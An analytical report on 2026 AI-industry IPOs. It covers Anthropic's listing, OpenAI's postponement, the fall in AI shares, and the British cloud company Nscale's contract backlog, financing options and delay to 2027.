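In October, Wang's sources said other companies did not want to compete with Anthropic for large investors' money. OpenAI apparently had the same concern. TMTPost reported that OpenAI was hurrying in October to raise about $30 billion privately, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, before Anthropic's IPO. By 30 October it had cut its target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and a week later it had raised the first $11 billion.

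Anthropic's IPO was large enough to affect other companies. Holtec, SB Energy, Oura, Firmus, AirTrunk and Nscale together hoped to raise less than $20 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic raised.

Competition from Anthropic does not explain all the postponements, though. Anthropic's plan to list had been public since June, when news reports already mentioned the autumn. Holtec and Oura knew this when they began their roadshows in September, yet they changed their minds within days. Firmus stopped after buyers refused its price, which is a more direct explanation.

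Some struggling IPOs were also far too small to compete with Anthropic for large funds' money. Chittum reported that, in the week of 19 October, the Chinese manufacturer Kepuni withdrew a $15 million offering and Gravitics, which develops space systems, cut the size of its offering by 60%.

Competition explains the later delays better, especially at SB Energy, whose executives were waiting to see how Anthropic's shares did. The explanation also suits the companies, which can say they made way for a record IPO without having to admit that their own price was too high. If competition had been the main obstacle, some of the postponed companies should have returned soon after Anthropic's sale closed on 20 November. By 3 December none had listed, and Nscale had moved its date to 2027. But that was only two weeks, including Thanksgiving, so the first months of 2027 will be a better test.

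### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had filed confidentially on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI developers were moving too fast and irresponsibly.

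Altman said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments. A listing could make this work harder, because public shareholders expect quarterly growth and may resist delaying a product. In *The real reason not to IPO*, a Semafor column, Albergotti (2026) rejected the theory that the fears about AI were a coordinated "psyop". Garfinkle also took the fears seriously, but wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss apocalyptic fears about the future than present concerns.

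OpenAI's finances would have given it good reason to wait. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion in the same quarter. The two companies may adjust their results differently, but investors would have compared the figures if both had listed in November.

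Slow growth was another possible problem. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

OpenAI's widely reported September revenue figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The later figure, $20 billion lower, therefore does not mean that revenue fell. By Anthropic's method, the two companies had about the same sales, so OpenAI's difficulty was mainly its costs.

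Market conditions are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision. When Altman spoke, Holtec had only just begun its roadshow, SB Energy and Oura had not postponed their IPOs, and the Federal Reserve had not yet raised rates. The worst falls in AI shares came weeks later. These later events cannot have caused the decision, though they may have confirmed it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can know how much safety mattered to Altman. Anthropic faced the same public concern, and the resignation that preceded Altman's interview was by one of its own employees, but it still listed two months later. Safety fears did not make an IPO impossible, although two companies can reasonably judge the risk differently. OpenAI's losses, and its ability to raise billions privately without publishing its accounts, explain the postponement at least as well.

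The delay did not cut off SoftBank's funding either. SoftBank had hoped to receive cash from the OpenAI and SB Energy listings, but it was still able to sell its bond after news that both were delayed. Makiko Yoshimura of S&P thought Arm's strong share price was protecting SoftBank's credit for the time being.

### The fall in AI shares

The stock market supports Semafor's claim less than the bond and the IPO do. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.36%, its worst day since April 2025. An index of American chipmakers fell about 12.3%, its worst day since March 2020. TMTPost reported that investors feared the new Congress and local governments would restrict data centre construction. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could affect about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028.

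The table shows how far shares fell that day, using TMTPost's figures.

| Company | Business | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Large cloud company and AI developer | 2.2% |
| Amazon | Large cloud company | 2.2% |
| Microsoft | Large cloud company | 3.6% |
| Nvidia | Chips | About 9% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | About 10% |
| Nebius | Neocloud | About 15% |
| AMD | Chips | About 17% |

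The large cloud companies fell less than the market as a whole, which fits Semafor's argument. But Nvidia fell almost as much as CoreWeave, and AMD fell more than Nebius, even though chipmakers are also near the top of the payment chain. Dependence on new construction explains the pattern better than a company's place in the chain. Nvidia and AMD need their customers to keep building, whereas Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft already own many data centres and earn money from other businesses.

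One day's prices are only a rough guide. The chip index recovered about 4.2% on 6 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, gained 1.09% that day but ended the week about 3.4% lower. Over the longer period since 6 October, the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost about half their value.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. Major US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI, and some Asian markets dropped by up to 4% the next morning, Stan reported. Anthropic's gain suggests that investors were choosing the company specifically rather than AI companies in general.

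Anthropic's IPO may even have hurt other companies. According to a Yahoo Finance headline on Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* page that day, Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron lost their earlier gains as Anthropic went public. Some funds may have sold chip shares to buy Anthropic's. If so, part of the fall in chip shares was temporary and unrelated to demand for chips. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments should increase that demand.

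## Nscale: what a postponed offering does to construction plans

Anthropic's suppliers have to raise money before they can build the computing capacity it has ordered. Nscale, the British AI cloud company, signed a six-year contract in August to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing from a site in West Virginia. Building the data centre will take at least $30 billion of debt and equity. Nscale's IPO would have raised about a tenth of that, but the company has postponed it to 2027.

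Nscale split from an Australian crypto mining group in 2024, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026). The prospectus it published on 18 September showed revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, more than 13 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $1.02 billion (Deutscher, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, 2026). The company had installed 25,000 AI chips, while its contracts called for about 461,000.

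### Why the backlog figures differ

The prospectus put Nscale's signed contracts at $103.4 billion, but other reports give totals as low as half that. In the table below, the early August figure comes from Dina's *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (2026) and the November figures from Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026). The other figures come from the prospectus, as reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026).

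| Date (2026) | Signed contracts | Of which active | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $58.4 billion | | Accounting rules, including $2 billion of lease payments |
| Early August | $51 billion | | Figure given to investors |
| 31 August | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | Nscale's own definition |
| 12 November | $105.8 billion | $6.4 billion | Nscale's own definition |

The totals differ mostly because Anthropic signed its contract on 25 August, too late for the two lower ones. Adding the contract's $44.6 billion to the June total gives $103 billion, almost exactly the figure for the end of August. The match is partly luck, because Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, also signed a large contract in August. The June total also follows a definition set by accounting standards, while Nscale chose its own definition for the later totals.

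Dina points out that a contract counts in full once both sides sign it, which can be years before any chips are running. The amounts for Anthropic and Microsoft, which together made up 85% of the August total, are maximums. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay for the computing they reserve whether or not they use it, but Nscale has to provide it first.

Before the prospectus appeared, The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* noted that Nscale had not disclosed how much of the total depended on construction milestones or other conditions. The prospectus showed that at least 43% did, because the Anthropic contract has such conditions.

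Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the $103.4 billion was 3,133 times Nscale's 2025 revenue, but the multiple is falling quickly. Its third-quarter revenue was about $167 million, or $670 million at an annual rate, and the November total was about 160 times the annualized figure.

### From a signed contract to revenue

A company that builds data centres for large customers usually signs a contract first, because few investors will pay for a building without a tenant. It then raises equity, normally by selling shares, because lenders, who provide the larger sum, will not lend without it. Once it has the equity and the loans, the company orders chips, puts up the building and connects the power. It earns revenue only when the customer can use the computing.

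If lenders cover 90% of the $30 billion that Nscale needs, the company has to find $3 billion of equity, about as much as it hoped to raise in its IPO. Every dollar of equity it lacks then delays nine dollars of loans. More cautious lenders might cover only 80%. Nscale would then need $6 billion of equity, and a $3 billion IPO would supply half of it.

Reports differ on how much computing Anthropic would get for its $30 billion. Nscale expects the West Virginia site, called Monarch, to have 2 gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts in 2031, according to a company announcement carried by AAP. But Deutscher reports that Anthropic's contract covers only about 460 megawatts. The smaller figure fits the price much better. At more than $50 billion per gigawatt, equipping 2 gigawatts with Nvidia servers would cost over $100 billion, far more than Anthropic has agreed to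 pay. Equipping 460 megawatts would cost about $23 billion, leaving $7 billion for the buildings and power supply.

Nscale does not need all the money at once. Planning documents put the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. That total is too low for 8 gigawatts at current chip prices, so it presumably describes a smaller plan. Even so, chips make up about two-thirds of the cost, and they are installed near the end of construction. Nscale could start on the site with much less than $30 billion, although chip suppliers may want deposits long before delivery, as they did from Firmus.

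The schedule leaves little room for delay. If Nscale had listed in mid-November, when Anthropic did, it would have had about 19 months until the middle of 2028. A listing in mid-March 2027 would leave about 15. If construction had to wait for the IPO money, the postponement would use up about a fifth of the original 19 months.

### Anthropic's right to leave

Nscale disclosed in its filing that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale does not obtain the financing or get the project running on time, according to 东方财富网. Anthropic can also end it if the computing does not meet strict standards for continuous supply. In September, no investor or lender had made a binding commitment to finance the project, 李 reports in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article on the prospectus.

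The termination right makes the contract weaker security for a loan than its size suggests. A lender would rely on Anthropic's payments for repayment, but Anthropic can cancel the contract if Nscale does not find enough lenders. Buyers of the shares face the same problem, since the contract's value depends on loans that nobody has promised. Companies often solve this by having investors, lenders and the customer sign on the same day, with each agreement taking effect only if the others do. That is hard to arrange when the equity depends on an IPO whose date keeps changing.

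Anthropic may not want to use its right to leave. In the third quarter it took a $5 billion charge for buying computing at short notice, so replacing 460 megawatts in 2028 could cost it more than waiting a few months. It could instead threaten to leave to negotiate a lower price. Nscale would be most at risk if computing became cheap, because Anthropic could then rent elsewhere and other tenants would not pay the old price.

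Nscale has found replacement customers before. In April, OpenAI withdrew from joint projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one, 李 reports. Anthropic took a site that Microsoft had left. This suggests that Nscale could survive losing a tenant, but it found all these replacements before AI shares fell in the autumn. The departures also show how easily customers can leave a project at an early stage.

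### How the IPO moved to 2027

Nscale's IPO was delayed for several reasons, including weak demand for shares. In October a source told Wang of Reuters that the company also still had to answer comments from SEC staff. The SEC normally publishes such comments only after it finishes reviewing a filing, so outsiders do not know what the staff asked or how serious their questions were.

On 18 October The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended an agreement to rent computing capacity at Loughton, in south-east England. Nscale had planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there by early 2027, but British grid officials told it they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, adds that a site in Norway had experienced cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire. Nscale said its other contracts with Microsoft were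 unaffected and that it was looking for another source of power for Loughton.

More money from an IPO would not have connected Loughton to the grid any sooner. The Loughton cancellation mattered to investors mainly because it showed how a signed contract could be lost. Nscale's reported contract total nevertheless rose by $2.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November. Either new contracts more than made up for Loughton or the company still counted some of the lost revenue.

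On 12 November, two days after The Telegraph reported that Nscale was considering a delay until 2027, the company filed an amended prospectus. Its debt was $5.5 billion at the end of September, up from $137.4 million three months earlier, Dina reports. The $3.1 billion of convertible notes that Nscale issued in September probably account for more than half of the increase. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $1.69 billion. Nscale still left the price range and the number of shares blank in the filing, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026), so it was not yet ready to take orders.

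The amended filing also contained a new warning: "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Nscale had previously said it had enough resources for at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more funding in 2027, 东方财富网 reports. The change weakens Nscale's position in any negotiation, because investors know it cannot wait indefinitely. It does not mean that Nscale was about to run out of cash, since a growing company can often make its cash last longer by ordering less.

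News of the move to 2027 came on 3 December. People familiar with the plans said Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could still change or even move forward. A second article, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to investors' wavering confidence in AI infrastructure and to the construction problems in Britain and Norway. Both articles relay a foreign media report without naming the outlet, and their details are so similar that they probably rely on the same report.

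To list in March, Nscale would need full-year 2026 accounts, because its September figures, like SB Energy's, will be out of date by then. It could then show buyers another quarter of revenue and any committed financing it had secured for Monarch.

### The gap in valuation

Nscale's managers hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, 东方财富网 reports. The company had raised $2 billion in March at a valuation of $14.6 billion (Nscale, 2026), so the managers wanted at least twice that valuation, while investors suggested 10% to 30% more. If the investors' range includes the $3 billion that Nscale hoped to raise, they valued the existing business at $13 billion to $16 billion, possibly less than in March.

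Nscale's contracts totaled $38 billion at the end of 2025 and had almost tripled by November. The managers could argue that doubling the valuation was modest by comparison. But the Anthropic contract, for which Nscale had no financing, made up two-thirds of the increase. Without it, the total rose by about 61%. Buyers could also ask why Nscale should be worth so much more than in March when shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, its older competitors, had lost about half their value in a month.

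Accepting the investors' valuation would dilute existing shareholders less than the gap between the two valuations suggests. To raise $3 billion, Nscale would have to sell 10% of the company at a valuation of $30 billion, or about 17% at $17.5 billion, the middle of the investors' range. Existing shareholders would keep 83% of the company instead of 90%, a stake about 8% smaller.

Waiting also risks losing the Anthropic contract. Suppose that loss would reduce Nscale's value by 40%, an invented figure close to the contract's share of the total. Waiting would then be a bad choice if it raised the chance of losing the contract by more than about 20 percentage points, even if it were certain to bring in $3 billion at the higher valuation. A four-month delay probably raises the chance by less than that, but a one-year delay might raise it by more.

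### Raising the money without an IPO

Nscale had other ways to raise money and had already used several. Private investors, including Nvidia, Dell and Citadel, had invested in its March round. In early September Nscale was discussing raising up to a further $3.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). The plan combined $1.5 billion of convertible notes, led by the investment firm Third Point, with about $2 billion from Nvidia.

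Convertible notes suit a company that disagrees with investors about its value. Nscale's noteholders can take shares instead of cash if the IPO goes well, or ask for their money back if it goes badly or never happens. Postponing the IPO therefore leaves Nscale with a debt that it may have expected to turn into equity. A bank considering a loan for Monarch would have to take that debt into account, although the bank's claim on the site might rank ahead of the noteholders'.

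Nscale also depends heavily on Nvidia, which committed $2 billion to the convertible financing, twice as much as the first filing disclosed. But Dina reports that Nvidia has no obligation to give Nscale priority for new chips or a better price. The amended filing appeared on the day that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Investors and founders told The Information that they expected Nvidia to make fewer deals as a result. Huang returned on 23 November, according to NPR, which may have eased that concern.

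Nvidia could also guarantee some of Nscale's obligations, as it did for SB Energy. It already supports about $860 million of Nscale's leases, 李 reports, compared with up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. If a guarantee for Monarch also took effect only once the buildings were finished, Nscale would still need equity for the construction.

Customers can help by paying in advance. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this is common in industries that need capital long before they have revenue. Anthropic could easily afford to prepay $3 billion, about 2% of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before its IPO, and that could replace the equity Nscale is missing. In return, Anthropic would want a lower price and some claim on the site in case Nscale failed. It would also lose much of the benefit of its termination right, since leaving is less attractive after paying a large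 deposit.

Borrowing more is the most obvious alternative, and Nscale has already borrowed for individual sites. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced two loans totalling about $3 billion for data centres in Texas and North Carolina. Both have investment-grade ratings and are delayed-draw loans, meaning the lenders commit a maximum sum and the company takes the money in stages as it needs it. Nscale had earlier borrowed $1.4 billion, which City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes as part of a wider move towards private lenders.

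The ratings show that lenders will judge a site on its own contracts, even when its owner is losing money. Microsoft has contracted for an Nscale site in Texas, and if the loan finances that site, the lenders can rely on one of the world's most creditworthy companies. Anthropic is much younger and was making an operating loss in the third quarter. Monarch also needs about ten times as much money as the two rated projects combined.

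At a high enough interest rate, the Anthropic contract would stop being worthwhile. Subtracting the project's $30 billion cost from the contract's full $44.6 billion leaves $14.6 billion. Suppose Nscale borrowed $27 billion and repaid the principal in equal instalments over six years. At 7% interest, it would pay $6.6 billion in interest and keep $8 billion for electricity, staff, taxes and shareholders. At 15%, the yield that CoreWeave's bonds briefly reached in October, only about $400 million would remain. The buildings and some of the equipment would still have value after six years, so the project could make money at rates somewhat above 10%, but debt can replace cheap equity only up to a point.

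If none of this raises enough, Nscale can build less. In September it was working on 11 data centre projects besides Monarch, according to Deutscher, and delaying some of them would free money for the Anthropic contract. It had also agreed to buy the software company Anyscale for about $1.65 billion. Reducing Monarch would be harder, because Anthropic has ordered a particular amount of computing by a particular date. If Anthropic agreed, Nscale could deliver it in smaller stages and use rent from the first buildings to help pay for the later ones.

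So far, the postponement has most clearly affected staffing. 东方财富网 reports that Justin Osofsky, Nscale's chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete. The problems at Loughton and in Norway came from power supplies and construction, and there is no evidence yet that a shortage of IPO money has stopped work on a data centre. If a shortage does stop work, it is most likely to do so at Monarch.

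### Switch and the other postponed companies

Switch is in a different position because it already operates data centres. It was a listed company until 2022, when the investment firms DigitalBridge and IFM Investors bought it for about $11 billion including debt. Rent from finished buildings gives it income while it waits, and it can slow its expansion if new capital is expensive, whereas Nscale has to build quickly to keep its largest contract.

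Switch has also revealed much less. Its filing was still confidential in October, when it moved its IPO to later in the year, and *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* gives no reason for the delay specific to Switch. US rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, so to list before Christmas, Switch would have had to do so by about the beginning of December.

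None of the seven postponed companies had listed by 3 December, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The table shows each company's latest reported plan.

| Company | Latest plan or decision | Date reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Holtec | Withdrew its filing | 25 September |
| AirTrunk | Possible listing in the first half of 2027 | October |
| Oura | IPO still shelved | 21 October |
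| Switch | IPO later in 2026 | 22 October |
| Firmus | Looking for private money | Mid-November |
| SB Energy | Updated its filing with newer accounts | 19 November |
| Nscale | IPO in the first quarter of 2027, probably March | 3 December |

Only Nscale's plan is recent enough to reflect how Anthropic's shares performed. SB Energy filed its update on the day the shares started trading, so it must have prepared the filing beforehand. The other plans date from before Anthropic's sale, and some from before the sharp fall in AI shares on 5 November.

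Anthropic's shares recovered from their early fall only at the end of November, so a company that waited for a lasting gain before starting its roadshow would have run into the Christmas holidays.

### How often withdrawn IPOs return

In the past, US companies that formally withdrew an IPO rarely completed one later. *Second Time Lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008) studied withdrawals between 1985 and 2000. It found that about one in five companies that filed for an IPO withdrew it, and only about 9% of the companies that withdrew went on to complete one.

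Lian and Wang (2009), in *Does the Market Incorporate Previous IPO Withdrawals When Pricing Second-Time IPOs?*, found that investors valued companies returning after a withdrawn IPO below similar companies listing for the first time. Part of this discount may come from the failed attempt, because new buyers know that earlier ones refused. It may also come from whatever made the company hard to sell originally, such as weak profits or a difficult founder.

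Of the seven companies, the 9% return rate applies directly only to Holtec, which withdrew a US filing. Firmus withdrew too, but in Australia. The rate is too pessimistic for SB Energy and Nscale because it excludes companies that recovered from a delay. Researchers count a postponed company as an ordinary completed IPO if it eventually lists under the same filing, and as a withdrawal if it gives up. A postponed company's chances presumably lie between that 9% and the 80% of all filers that complete their IPOs, which is too wide a range to predict what Nscale will do in March.

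Switch would be hard to include in a modern version of the study. At the time of the original, companies could not file confidentially in the United States as they can now, so researchers could see failed attempts that would stay hidden today. If Switch dropped its plan before publishing a prospectus, it might never appear among the withdrawals.

Private money was also much scarcer in the 1990s. Nscale raised $3 billion from private investors in September 2026, but a company that withdrew its offering in the 1990s could rarely do that, and many had to sell themselves or shrink. Plentiful private money could make second attempts to go public more common, because more companies survive to try again, or rarer, if those companies no longer need the public market.
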